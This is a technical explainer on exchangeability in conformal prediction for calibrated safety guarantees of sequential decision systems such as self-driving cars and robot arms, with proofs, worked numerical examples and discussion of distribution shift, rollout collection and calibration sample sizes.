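# Exchangeability in the calibration of safety guarantees for sequential decision systems, and how it fails under distribution shift

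## What a calibrated safety guarantee is and where exchangeability enters

A calibrated safety guarantee is a probability statement about the next run of a robot, vehicle or software agent that includes a number computed from recorded runs. An example is "With probability at least 90%, the pedestrian stays within 1.2 metres of the predicted path." An engineer chooses the 90% in advance and computes the 1.2 metres, usually with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a collection of past errors into a bound on the next one.

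The method requires very little, which explains much of its popularity in robotics. In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey for control engineers, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) recommend it for systems built around neural networks, where older techniques that check every possible behaviour become too slow. The method needs no model of how pedestrians walk, or even a good predictor, because a poor predictor gets a wide bound that is still correct. The guarantee also holds for a finite number of runs, not just in the limit of infinite data.

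The guarantee requires exchangeability. Roughly, this means that the next run could equally well have appeared anywhere in the sequence of recorded runs, so its position would not identify it. Statisticians have studied this property since Bruno de Finetti's work of 1929. The assumption is mild for repeated draws from an urn but strong for a machine that acts over time in a changing environment, among people who may react to it.

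### The car and the pedestrian

This section uses the example of a car approaching an intersection that a pedestrian may cross. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland et al., 2023) sets up such a scene with four pedestrians in CARLA, a driving simulator. One pedestrian is enough here, as in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025), which develops its theory around a car and a single pedestrian.

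The car follows a *policy*, the rule by which it chooses steering and acceleration from what it observes. A *rollout* is one run under that policy from a starting state to a fixed time horizon T. At the start of each rollout, a predictor, typically a neural network trained on older recordings, outputs a path for the pedestrian, with one position for each time step up to T. The pedestrian then walks a different path.

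The *nonconformity score* is a single number that measures how wrong the prediction was over a rollout. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions over all time steps. If the pedestrian's predicted position is off by 0.3 metres for most of the rollout and by 1.1 metres at one moment, the score is 1.1.

Suppose the engineer has n recorded rollouts, the *calibration rollouts*, each with its score, and computes a threshold q from these scores. This threshold is the radius of a tube around the predicted path. If the next rollout's score is at most q, the pedestrian stays inside the tube for the whole rollout. *Coverage* is the probability that this happens, and the target is 1 − α, where α is the miscoverage level (0.1 for a 90% target).

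### Exchangeability

The calibration rollouts Z₁, …, Zₙ and the deployment rollout Zₙ₊₁, which the guarantee covers, are exchangeable if reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. That is, (Z₁, …, Zₙ₊₁) and (Z_σ(1), …, Z_σ(n+1)) have the same distribution for every permutation σ of the n + 1 indices. Someone who sees all n + 1 rollouts without labels must then give each the same probability, 1/(n + 1), of being the deployment rollout.

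Independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) rollouts are always exchangeable, because their joint probability is a product of n + 1 factors from the same distribution, and reordering the rollouts only reorders the factors.

Exchangeable variables need not be independent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a counterexample with two variables that can each be 0 or 1. In the running example, 1 could mean that the pedestrian crossed. Let the outcomes (0,0) and (1,1) have probability 1/8 each, and (0,1) and (1,0) have probability 3/8 each. Swapping the two variables leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the pair is exchangeable. Each variable is 0 or 1 with probability 1/2, so if they were independent, every outcome would have probability 1/4. But here, when the first variable is 0, the second is three times as likely to be 1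 as 0.

A more practical kind of dependence comes from a shared unknown. Suppose the car's camera is mounted at a slightly crooked angle that nobody has measured, and the same car and camera are used for the calibration rollouts and then in deployment. Given the angle, the rollouts may be i.i.d., but they are dependent for someone who doesn't know the angle, because each rollout gives information about it. They are still exchangeable, because a mixture of exchangeable distributions is exchangeable. De Finetti's theorem gives a converse for infinite sequences, which is that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. ones. If a mechanic remounts the camera between calibration and deployment, the old and new rollouts are no longer exchangeable, because the n old rollouts share one angle and the new rollout has another.

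So exchangeability tolerates ignorance about the conditions, provided the calibration rollouts and the deployment rollout stand in the same relation to them.

### The split conformal rule and its proof

Split conformal prediction sets q by sorting. Compute the n calibration scores, put them in increasing order, and let q be the k-th smallest, where

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. If k comes out larger than n, there are too few rollouts and the rule returns q = ∞, a tube that covers everything and is of no use to a planner.

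With n = 99 and α = 0.1, the formula gives k = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90. The threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 scores, so nine scores lie above it. The formula uses n + 1 because it counts the deployment rollout as well as the n calibration rollouts. This changes the threshold at n = 100, where the plain 90th percentile would be the 90th smallest score, with coverage of only 90/101, or 89.1%. The formula gives the 91st smallest score instead, which raises coverage to 90.1%.

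The coverage proof is short. Call the deployment score Sₙ₊₁, and assume for the moment that no two scores are equal.

1. Sₙ₊₁ is at most q exactly when it ranks among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores. If it lies below q, at most k − 1 calibration scores lie below it, so its rank is at most k. If it lies above q, at least k calibration scores lie below it, so its rank is at least k + 1.
2. The rank of Sₙ₊₁ is equally likely to be any of 1, 2, …, n + 1. Exchanging the deployment rollout with the i-th calibration rollout leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so score i has the same probability of holding rank r as the deployment score has. Exactly one of the n + 1 scores holds rank r. The n + 1 equal probabilities therefore add up to one, and each is 1/(n + 1).
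3. Hence the probability that Sₙ₊₁ is at most q is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α because of the rounding up.

In the worked example, coverage is 90/100, exactly the target. Without ties, coverage exceeds 1 − α by less than 1/(n + 1), and ties can only raise it.

Only step 2 uses exchangeability, which implies that the rank of the last score is uniformly distributed. This is the only statistical fact the guarantee relies on. Step 1 holds for any list of distinct numbers, and step 3 is arithmetic. None of the steps depends on the predictor's accuracy, the shape of the error distribution or the length of the rollout.

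Step 2 requires more than identical distributions. Suppose a bug in the data pipeline makes all 99 calibration files copies of one rollout, while the deployment rollout is an independent draw from the same distribution. All 100 scores still have the same distribution. But the 90th smallest of the 99 calibration scores is the score of that one rollout, and the deployment score falls below it half the time. Coverage is therefore 50% instead of the stated 90%.

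In another respect step 2 asks for less than exchangeable rollouts: all it needs is a uniform rank for the last *score*. Exchangeable rollouts deliver this if the engineer fixes the score function, and so the predictor inside it, before looking at the calibration rollouts. The "split" in the name refers to this separation of training data from calibration data. In CARLA, for example, the team collected 2,600 pedestrian trajectories and used 1,000 for training, 1,500 for calibration and 100 for testing. As Angelopoulos and colleagues explain, a model that has trained on the calibration data will probably fit them better than it fits a new case. The calibration scores then come out too small, the deployment score tends towards the high ranks, and q is too low. (Training data need not be independent of the rest. It is enough that the calibration and deployment rollouts are exchangeable given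 the training data.)

The resulting 90% is a *marginal guarantee*, meaning it averages over the draw of both the calibration rollouts and the deployment rollout. Checking it by experiment requires repeating the whole procedure, each time with new calibration rollouts, a new q and one new deployment rollout. The survey by Lindemann and colleagues does this for a simulated robot with noisy sensors, using a 95% target. Over 500 repetitions, empirical coverage was 96.3%, 94.7% and 95.7% with 100, 500 and 1,000 calibration samples respectively, which is about the scatter expected from that many repetitions. An engineer who calibrates once has a single q, whose coverage may be above or below the target. A *calibration-conditional guarantee* is a stronger claim because it gives a confidence level that the coverage of that particular q meets the target, and it requires a more cautious choice of k.

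### From a bound on error to a statement about safety

So far the guarantee applies only to the predictor's errors, which does not by itself make the system safe. For that, the planner has to avoid the whole tube.

Say the car must stay at least b = 0.5 metres from the pedestrian, and calibration gave q = 1.2 metres. The planner then keeps the car at least b + q = 1.7 metres from the *predicted* position at every time step. If the pedestrian is inside the tube, the actual position is within 1.2 metres of the predicted one, and by the triangle inequality the car is at least 1.7 − 1.2 = 0.5 metres from the actual pedestrian. This holds at every step of the rollout. Every rollout whose score is at most q is therefore a safe rollout, and

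probability of a safe rollout ≥ probability that the score is at most q ≥ 1 − α.

Lindemann and colleagues prove the result for a wider class of safety constraints. If the constraint can change by at most L for each metre the pedestrian moves (a Lipschitz constant of L), the planner adds a margin of L × q. The case above uses plain distance, for which L is 1.

The argument depends on two conditions that calibration data cannot guarantee, however much is collected. First, a plan must exist. When q is large, the tubes can fill the road, and the car may find no route that avoids them. In CARLA, planning the whole drive once at the start was infeasible for this sort of reason, so the car replanned twice a second over a five-second horizon. Second, the pedestrian's path must not depend on what the car does. Lindemann and colleagues explicitly assume this and argue that it holds approximately for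 a car that drives conservatively.

A score above q means that the pedestrian left the tube at some moment, but this need not cause an accident. The car may have been thirty metres away, or the pedestrian may have stepped back onto the pavement. So α is only an upper bound on the accident rate, and the true rate can be far lower. It is therefore dangerous to infer from a fleet's accident-free record that its bound holds. Pedestrians may be leaving the tube far more often than α, and avoiding accidents only because of the geometry of the encounters.

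In the CARLA test the permitted failure rate was 5%, and the car violated the safety distance in 1 of 100 runs. If the true rate were 5%, one or fewer violations would occur in about 4% of such tests, so the data suggest a rate below the limit. Part of this gap comes from how the team built the tube. They computed a separate threshold for each time step and divided the 5% among 30 steps, so that the failure probabilities of the steps add up to at most 5%. With 1,500 calibration trajectories, each threshold is then the second-largest calibration score for its step. Errors at neighbouring steps tend to occur together, so adding their probabilities counts the same bad rollout several times. In an earlier simulation with the same construction, 498 of 500 test trajectories stayed in their tubes, where the target was again 95%. Using one score per rollout, the maximum over time, avoids this overcounting.

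Lindemann and colleagues take the 1 in 100 as confirmation of their theorem, which slightly overstates what it shows. To keep the planning problem solvable, they let the planner relax the safety constraint for a penalty, and they used the smallest of several thresholds instead of the matching one the theorem requires. More importantly, the 100 test trajectories came from the same batch of simulations as the calibration trajectories, so exchangeability held by construction. The experiment is a fair check of the planner and the arithmetic, but it doesn't test how the car would do among pedestrians from somewhere else.

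### How much coverage a shift can cost

If the deployment rollout comes from a different distribution, step 2 of the proof fails, and with no limit on the difference coverage can fall to nothing. With a limit, something survives. The simplest such limit uses the *total variation distance*, which *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines in the standard way as the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

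TV(P, Q) = sup over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|.

It is 0 when P and Q are identical and 1 when they never produce the same outcomes.

Let the calibration rollouts be independent draws from P, and let the deployment rollout be an independent draw from Q. Hold the calibration rollouts fixed for a moment. Then q is a fixed number, and "the score is at most q" is an event, A. By the definition of total variation distance,

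Q(A) ≥ P(A) − TV(P, Q).

This is true whatever value q happened to take, so it stays true on averaging over all the calibration rollouts that might have come up. The average of P(A) is the coverage for a deployment rollout from P, and the rank proof has already shown that to be at least 1 − α. Therefore

coverage under Q ≥ 1 − α − TV(P, Q).

With α = 0.1 and a distance of 0.05, coverage is at least 85%. An engineer who wants 90% despite the shift can calibrate at α = 0.05, which for n = 99 means using the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th.

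The bound can be nearly exact. Suppose 5% of deployment rollouts feature a kind of pedestrian that never occurs in the calibration data, such as a child chasing a ball, and the predictor misses by more than q in all of these rollouts. The remaining 95% are as before. The distance is 0.05, the bound gives 85%, and the true coverage is 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5%.

The total variation bound can also be too loose to be useful. If each rollout includes a date stamp, calibration rollouts from March and deployment rollouts from April never coincide, so the distance between their distributions is 1 and the bound guarantees nothing, even if pedestrians walk exactly as they did before. Comparing the distributions of scores instead of rollouts fixes this, and the bound still holds because its derivation uses only events that concern the score. Those events all have the form "the score is at most some number",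 so the bound can use the largest difference in probability over them alone. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is never larger than total variation. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) finds that it is often much smaller, and constructs a case in which a total variation bound allows for a coverage loss of 2, when the maximum possible loss is 1, while the Kolmogorov–Smirnov version still supports a 90% interval.

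*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) calls the loss of coverage the *coverage gap* and bounds it by a weighted sum of total variation terms, one for each calibration point, so that points resembling the deployment case can be given more weight. A mild departure from exchangeability then reduces coverage only slightly, but it is difficult to know that the departure is mild. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that estimating total variation distance is impractical without the densities of P and Q, and before deployment an engineer usually has neither density and no sample from Q. The transfer bound can turn an assumed shift size into an amount of lost coverage, but the assumption has to come from elsewhere.

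The bound also assumes that the rollouts are independent, so it does not help when they are dependent. In the example of the 99 copied files, P and Q are the same, so the distance between them is zero, but coverage is still 50%.

Exchangeability between calibration and deployment fails in three ways. The first is dependence in time, which occurs when the scores come from successive stretches of one long run. Neighbouring scores then resemble each other, so 99 of them carry less information than scores from 99 separate rollouts. The second is policy-induced shift, in which the system's own policy changes the distribution of rollouts. In an example from Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, data on people crossing in front of a slow car no longer apply once the car accelerates. The third is external shift, which comes from the surroundings, for instance when a car calibrated in a simulator is driven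 in real traffic and weather.

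## Collecting rollouts that are exchangeable with deployment

An engineer can avoid the problem of dependence between time steps by treating each rollout as a single data point, however long it is.

The time steps inside a rollout are not i.i.d. If a pedestrian is 0.8 metres off the predicted path now, the distance will be about the same half a second later. Predictions also get worse further ahead, so errors at step 50 tend to be larger than errors at step 1. Swapping those two steps would give an implausible recording in which the pedestrian jumps across the road and back, but swapping two whole rollouts gives an equally plausible data set. *Conformal Prediction Regions for Time Series using Linear Complementarity Programming* (Cleaveland, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses full rollouts as calibration data for this reason.

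Whole rollouts can be i.i.d. by construction. Let Xᵢ be the starting state of rollout i, and let Wᵢ stand for everything that chance decides during it, such as sensor noise and the pedestrian's choices. Under a fixed policy π, the rollout is

Zᵢ = F(Xᵢ, Wᵢ; π),

where F describes how the car and its surroundings evolve over T steps. If the pairs (Xᵢ, Wᵢ) are i.i.d. and neither F nor π changes, then the rollouts are i.i.d. too, because the same function is applied to i.i.d. inputs. The score is another fixed function, so the scores are also i.i.d. None of this restricts the dependence between steps inside a rollout. The cost is that 100 rollouts of 50 steps give only 100 calibration scores, although the log contains 5,000 errors.

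### The conditions, in order

1. Starting states come from the same distribution in calibration and deployment. The runs need not all start in the same state. The starting state includes anything that affects the run, whether or not the system can observe it, so a bottle's contents count even if the robot's camera can't see them.

2. The policy and the software stay the same. The engineer freezes them first and collects calibration rollouts afterwards. *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-free Optimal Control of Linear Stochastic Systems* (2024) describes this order for a simple controller: choose the feedback gain, which sets how strongly the controller corrects an error, on separate training data, and then compute the calibration trajectories for that gain. A frozen policy can still react to what it observes. It can even learn during a run, provided it starts every run from the same stored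 settings.

3. The horizon is the same. The largest error over 100 steps is at least as large as the largest error over the first 50, so a threshold from 50-step rollouts is too low for 100-step ones.

4. Resets are independent. Before each run the engineer draws a new starting state and clears whatever the last run left behind, such as the policy's memory, a half-built map or a displaced chair. If a robot starts each run where the last one ended, its runs form a chain.

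5. The score is fixed before calibration. This includes the predictor, any weights on the time steps and the treatment of missing data.

6. Every run counts. The engineer keeps all of them, or drops runs by a rule that also limits what the guarantee covers.

Dietterich and Hostetler (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Intervals for Markov Decision Process Trajectories*, include most of these conditions in their theorem. A Markov decision process is a model in which the next state depends only on the current state, the chosen action and chance. They draw starting states independently from a distribution P₀, follow a fixed policy for H steps and bound a quantity such as the cumulative reward at every step. One of their test problems is controlling tamarisk, an invasive tree, in a simulated river network with seven sections. Each section starts empty, invaded or planted with a native tree, with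 equal probability. They simulated 9,000 rollouts of 50 steps and kept 5,000 of them for testing. Their conformal intervals reached the target coverage in all 16 combinations of data size and coverage target they tried.

That coverage is an average over P₀, and the failures can cluster in particular starting states. Dietterich and Hostetler checked for this with 90% intervals. In their test, 18.8% of the rollouts that started with one native tree and six tamarisks left the interval, as did all of those that started with seven native trees. Both figures rest on little data, because only about 16 of the 5,000 test rollouts would have had the first start and about two would have had the second, which has a probability of 1 in 2,187. The check is still worth copying, because an operator who always deploys from the same kind of starting state is not drawing from P₀.

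In a simulator, most of the conditions take only computing time to meet. For their CARLA study, Lindemann and colleagues gave the pedestrians random starting points, goals and speeds in each run. The simulator ran in real time, so 2,600 runs of 30 seconds took nearly 22 hours. Resetting a physical robot and keeping its conditions unchanged is harder, so it helps to state the exchangeability assumption. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, do so for a robot that estimates its state from incomplete measurements. They assume that the calibration rollouts and the future rollout are exchangeable and come from the same closed-loop process, which includes the robot, its estimator and its controller. Calibration also requires the true state, which the robot doesn't have in deployment. Calibration may therefore have to be done in a laboratory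 with extra sensors, and the engineer would then have to argue that starting states and disturbances there match those in deployment.

### Covering every time step

A large error at a single step can cause a collision, so the bound has to hold at all T steps of a rollout. The engineer can either score each rollout by its largest error, as in the running example, or use a union bound, as in the CARLA study. The union bound gives each step its own threshold with miscoverage α/T, so that the failure probabilities add up to at most α.

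The union bound needs far more data than the maximum score. A threshold with miscoverage level a is finite only if ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉ ≤ n, which means n ≥ 1/a − 1. For T = 50 and α = 0.1, the maximum score uses a = 0.1 and needs n ≥ 9, while the union bound uses a = 0.1/50 = 0.002 and needs n ≥ 499.

| | Maximum score | Union bound |
|---|---|---|
| Miscoverage level per threshold | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| Fewest rollouts for a finite threshold | 9 | 499 |
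| Threshold with 499 rollouts | 450th smallest of the 499 maxima | Largest of the 499 errors, at each step |
| Rollouts needed to leave nine scores above the threshold | 99 | 4,999 |

At the minimum number of rollouts, the threshold is the largest recorded score, so a single extreme run determines it. The last row compares the methods above this minimum, where the union bound needs about fifty times as many rollouts.

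The union bound exceeds its target coverage by more when errors at different steps are more positively correlated. With 499 rollouts, the error at each step falls outside its bound with probability 0.002. If errors at the 50 steps were independent, the whole rollout would stay inside the bounds with probability 0.998⁵⁰, or 90.5%, close to the 90% target. If each rollout's error had the same rank at every step, the same rollouts would fail at every step and coverage would be 99.8%. Real rollouts lie between these cases. Dietterich and Hostetler measured the effect on simulated data with ten quantities per data point. The union bound came close to its target when the quantities were independent, but when every pair had a correlation of 0.9, it gave intervals 33% wider than the maximum score did at an 80% target.

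The data requirement affected the CARLA study. A 30-second drive with two decisions per second has 60 steps, but Lindemann and colleagues divided their allowed 5% failure probability among only 30, citing the limited number of calibration runs. Dividing it among all 60 would have made each threshold the largest of 1,500 errors. Their thresholds support a 95% guarantee over any 30 steps, but the failure probabilities add up to 10% over the full drive, so the union bound guarantees only 90%. Using each rollout's maximum score over all 60 steps would have required only 19 rollouts for a finite threshold at 95%.

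*Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) calls the union bound naive and uses a maximum score instead. But a plain maximum gives every step the same radius. If the typical error is 0.1 metres at step 1 and 2 metres at step 50, the late errors determine the maximum, and the tube is several metres wide from the start. Dividing each error by the typical error at its step before taking the maximum avoids this. The threshold is then a ratio, so a threshold of 1.5 means a radius of 0.15 metres at step 1 and 3 metres at step 50.

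The scales must come from rollouts that are not used again in calibration. Dietterich and Hostetler set aside 100 rollouts in the tamarisk problem to estimate a standard deviation for each step. Cleaveland and colleagues split their calibration data in two. They use the first part to search for the weights w₁, …, w_T that minimize the threshold for max(w₁R₁, …, w_T R_T), where R_t is the error at step t. They require the weights to sum to one, since otherwise setting every weight to zero would make the threshold zero. They then compute the actual threshold C on the second part, and the radius at step t is C/w_t.

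Both methods cover only the moments at which the engineer measured the error. Jahanshahi and Chen cover the time between measurements with a bound on how fast the error can grow. For example, if the error can grow by at most 1.5 metres per second and measurements are half a second apart, a radius of 1.2 metres has to widen to 1.95 metres by the end of each interval. This growth bound is a separate assumption that exchangeability does not support.

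### Pooled time steps and windows from the same run

The most tempting mistake is to pool all the time steps, so that 20 rollouts of 50 steps seem to provide 1,000 calibration scores. Notation can also hide the difference between steps and trajectories. In *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025), which estimates how well a policy performs, n is the number of stored steps in the main text and the number of trajectories in a proof. The paper points this out, but a reader who takes a sample size from such a formula has to check which n it uses.

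When errors from all steps are pooled, a bound that covers 90% of steps may cover no complete rollout. If errors grow with time, the largest 10% may be the last five steps of every rollout, so every pedestrian leaves the tube before the end. Coverage is then on target per step but far below target per rollout.

Second, pooling inflates the sample size. Suppose the error is constant within each rollout, so that the 1,000 numbers contain only 20 different values. At a 99% target, the rule selects the 991st smallest number, which is the largest of the 20 values. A new rollout stays below it with probability 20/21, or 95.2%. Applied to rollouts, the rule would have returned q = ∞, because a 99% target needs at least 99 rollouts. An engineer can detect this problem by leaving out one whole rollout at a time and recomputing the threshold. If the threshold changes a lot, the effective sample is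 much smaller than the number of logged values.

Cutting several windows from one run is a milder version of the same mistake. A ten-minute drive gives twenty 30-second windows, but they share a driver, a street and perhaps the same group of pedestrians. The mistake is easy to miss if the engineer shuffles all the windows before splitting them into calibration and test sets, because each test window then comes from the same run as some of the calibration windows. Coverage looks right in that test, but drops when the engineer puts all the windows from a run in the same set. One fix is to draw a single window at random from each run, so that the guarantee covers a random window from a new run.

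Independent rollouts support coverage guarantees for new runs, but predicting the next stretch of a continuing run needs other methods. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Temporal Dependence* draws this distinction for medical forecasting, where cross-sectional validity concerns coverage across patients and longitudinal validity concerns coverage over time.

### Runs that share the weather

Runs from the same scene or day share some conditions even if the engineer resets everything they can. This breaks exchangeability if the deployment run does not share those conditions.

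Suppose a day is dry with probability 0.8 and rainy with probability 0.2. On dry days the scores are independent and uniform between 0 and 1 metre, and on rainy days between 1 and 2 metres. An engineer records 99 rollouts in one day, without noting the weather, and takes the 90th smallest score as the threshold.

If deployment is later the same day in the same weather, all 100 rollouts share one hidden draw. They are dependent but exchangeable, like the rollouts that share a crooked camera, and coverage is exactly 90%.

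If deployment is on another day with its own independent weather, there are four cases:

- With probability 0.64 both days are dry, and coverage is 90%.
- With probability 0.04 both days are rainy, and coverage is again 90%.
- With probability 0.16 calibration is dry and deployment rainy. Every new score exceeds the threshold, so coverage is 0%.
- With probability 0.16 calibration is rainy and deployment dry, and coverage is 100%.

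Average coverage is 0.68 × 0.9 + 0.16, or 77.2%. If the engineer knows that the calibration day was dry, coverage is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. As with the 99 copied files, each rollout on its own has the same distribution, so the coverage loss comes entirely from the shared draw.

The engineer can fix this by giving each calibration rollout its own draw of the weather, for example by recording one rollout on each of 99 days with independent weather. The 99 calibration rollouts and the deployment rollout are then i.i.d., and coverage is 90% again. The threshold rises to about 1.5 metres, which covers every dry rollout but only half of the rainy ones. If 99 days are too many, the engineer can record several runs per day and treat each day as one unit, scored by its worst run. This still needs at least nine days for a 90% target, and the bound then applies to all the runs of a new day together, provided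 that day has no more runs than the calibration days.

The symptom is that scores from the same day lie closer together than scores from different days. Runs from a single day can't show this, however many there are. The same applies to runs that share a building, test driver or batch of sensors.

### Changes between runs and tuned scores

If a policy keeps learning between runs, it changes slightly each time, so the deployment run uses the latest version while most of the calibration scores come from earlier ones. The staff who play the pedestrians also change, walking in front of the car more boldly as they get used to it.

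Such drift usually shows up as a trend when the engineer plots scores in the order of collection. A permutation test is a more precise check. The engineer computes the correlation between score and run number, shuffles the scores many times, and counts how often a shuffled order gives a correlation at least as strong. Under exchangeability every order is equally likely, so the test needs no further assumptions. Passing is only weak evidence, because the test compares the calibration runs with each other, and 99 runs from one dry day would pass. There is also no simple way to correct for a drifting policy afterwards, so the engineer has to freeze the policy first.

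Tuning the score on the calibration data leaves no such trend. An engineer might try five predictors, compute q for each and keep the one with the smallest q. Each threshold misses with probability at most α, but choosing the smallest favours a predictor that happened to do well on these rollouts. By the union bound, the chosen threshold misses with probability at most 5α, so at α = 0.1 the proof supports only 50% coverage. The actual loss of coverage is usually much smaller, especially with many rollouts and similar predictors, but the 90% guarantee no longer holds. Typically q shrinks with each round of tuning while errors on fresh rollouts stay the same. Choosing the predictor on one set of rollouts and calibrating on another restores the guarantee.

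### Discarded runs and guarantees for unsafe runs only

Test teams often delete aborted runs, which tend to have the worst scores, because the log is incomplete or the safety driver took over. Suppose 10% of runs are aborted and would all have scored higher than every finished run. The engineer keeps 90 of 100 attempts and uses the 82nd smallest score as the threshold. A new finished run scores below that threshold with probability 82/91, but only 90% of runs finish, so coverage over all runs is 81%. The deletion shows up as a gap between the number of runs started and the number of scores.

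A better rule is to assign every aborted run a score of infinity. This keeps the scores exchangeable because the same rule applies to the deployment run. With five aborts in 100 runs, the threshold is the 91st smallest score, which is still finite. With ten aborts, the threshold is infinite, as it should be for a system that fails to finish a tenth of its runs.

An engineer may select runs if the guarantee covers only runs of the selected kind. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, calibrate only on unsafe runs. Their robot arm tilts an opaque bottle that may be full of rice or empty, and a spill counts as a failure. A world model, a neural network that predicts the consequences of actions, estimates the probability that the next short sequence of actions will cause a spill. If the estimate reaches a threshold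 ε, the robot stops and uses a fallback.

To set ε, Kim and colleagues recorded 50 runs that ended in a spill. The score of each run is one minus the spill probability that the model had predicted for the actions that caused it, so a high score means that the model failed to see the spill coming. With α = 0.12, the rule takes the 45th smallest of the 50 scores, and ε is one minus that score. The guarantee is

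probability(robot accepts the actions | the actions would cause a spill) ≤ 0.12.

The recorded spill runs therefore need to be exchangeable only with future runs that would end in a spill. The proportion of full bottles can change without affecting the guarantee, but a different kind of spill, such as one from a bottle with a wider neck, could invalidate it.

The guarantee does not limit how often the robot stops unnecessarily. Kim and colleagues tested two world models, one using only a camera and the other using a camera and a touch sensor. The camera-only model had assigned a low probability to many real spills, so calibration set its threshold at ε = 0.02, compared with 0.24 for the model with touch. With full bottles, each robot spilled in 7 of 50 runs (14%), which is consistent with the 12% limit for so few trials. With empty bottles, the robot with touch went ahead in 60% of runs,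 compared with 18% for the camera-only robot.

The guarantee also does not bound the probability that an accepted action causes a spill, which someone near the robot might want to know. That probability depends on how common full bottles are. In the tests, which used equal numbers of full and empty bottles, 7 of the 16 pours that the camera-only robot carried out were spills (44%), compared with 7 of 37 (19%) for the robot with touch. Both robots had the same guarantee and the same spill rate with full bottles.

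## How many rollouts are needed and what the guarantee then covers

Even when exchangeability holds, the number of rollouts limits how small α can be and how much the engineer can claim about the specific threshold they computed.

### The smallest calibration set

For a finite threshold, the rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ must be at most n. This requires α(n + 1) ≥ 1, which gives the minimum already used to compare the maximum score with the union bound:

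n ≥ 1/α − 1.

The minimum number of rollouts grows from 9 for a 90% target to 999 for a 99.9% target (α = 0.001). With the minimum number of rollouts, n, the threshold is the largest recorded score, and a new score exceeds it with probability 1/(n + 1).

With 99 rollouts, doubling the largest score is not enough for a 99.9% guarantee without an assumption about how large scores can get. If scores vary over many orders of magnitude, a new score that exceeds the largest of the 99 usually exceeds it by far more than a factor of two, so the miss rate stays close to 1%. A known limit on walking speed would help, but the guarantee would then depend on that limit as well as on the data.

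### Counting failures

The engineer can also do without a threshold: fix the policy and its safety margin, run n rollouts and count the failures. If the rollouts are i.i.d. and each fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

With no failures in 1,000 rollouts, the bound is 0.30%. One failure raises it to 0.47%, and five raise it to 1.05%. The single violation in the 100 CARLA test runs gives a bound of 4.7%, just below the permitted 5%.

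To certify a failure rate of at most 0.1% by counting failures, the engineer needs 2,995 rollouts without a failure, about three times the 999 that conformal prediction needs for α = 0.001. The counting bound holds with 95% confidence, while the conformal guarantee is marginal, meaning that it averages over calibration sets. For 95% confidence that the largest of n calibration scores has at least 99.9% coverage, the engineer needs 0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which again gives 2,995. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) points out how similar the two calculations are. When counting, the engineer fixes the margin and observes how many rollouts exceed it, whereas when calibrating, the engineer fixes how many may exceed it and computes the margin from the data.

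Counting lets the engineer measure collisions directly, instead of every time a pedestrian leaves the tube. The bound fails, however, if someone adjusts the margin after seeing the results, so *Conformal Tradeoffs* (Zwart, 2026) recommends calibrating on one data set, freezing the rule and counting on a separate audit set. The exact binomial bound then applies to any rate the engineer named in advance, including the rate of needless stops, which coverage does not determine. Zwart developed this for two-class classifiers, but the argument only needs a yes-or-no outcome for each rollout. The bound also fails if the engineer audits several rules and reports the best one.

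Counting failures also requires test rollouts that resemble deployment. A thousand rollouts without a failure in a simulator only bound the failure rate in the simulator. The rollouts must be independent too. Suppose a car fails every rollout on icy days, which are 5% of all days, and never fails otherwise. If the team does all its testing on one random day, it has a 95% chance of recording 1,000 rollouts without a failure and reporting a bound of 0.3%, although the failure rate on a new day is 5%.

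### The coverage of one computed threshold

Most engineers calibrate once and then deploy, so they care about the coverage of the particular threshold they have. If F(s) is the probability that a new score is at most s, the actual coverage of a threshold q is F(q), which varies from one calibration set to the next. For i.i.d. continuous scores, the distribution of F(q) can be derived in three steps.

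1. F(Sᵢ) is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 whatever the distribution of the scores, because 10% of scores fall in the lowest tenth of their distribution, 20% in the lowest fifth, and so on.
2. F preserves order, so F(q) is the k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers.
3. The k-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers has a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Its mean is k/(n + 1), and its variance is k(n + 1 − k)/((n + 1)²(n + 2)).

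The mean is the marginal coverage from the rank proof. Ties can only shift the distribution upwards.

With n = 99 and k = 90, the standard deviation of coverage is 3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets give a threshold with less than 90% coverage, and 6% give one with less than 85%. With nine rollouts, the standard deviation is 9 points, and 13% of calibration sets give coverage below 80%. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows this variation on synthetic data by repeating the whole procedure with fresh samples and measuring coverage each time. With a small calibration set, coverage varied so widely that the marginal guarantee was a poor indicator of a given predictor's coverage.

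In *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction*, Marques (2023) used the Beta law to work out sample sizes. The last two columns below give the smallest n for which actual coverage is within 5 points or 1 point of the target with 95% probability.

| Target coverage | Finite threshold | Within 5 points | Within 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 241 | 6,142 |
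| 90% | 9 | 128 | 3,448 |
| 95% | 19 | 29 | 1,806 |

High targets seem to need few rollouts in this table only because it measures precision in absolute terms. At a 95% target, "within 5 points" allows a miss rate of almost 10%, nearly twice the 5% the engineer asked for.

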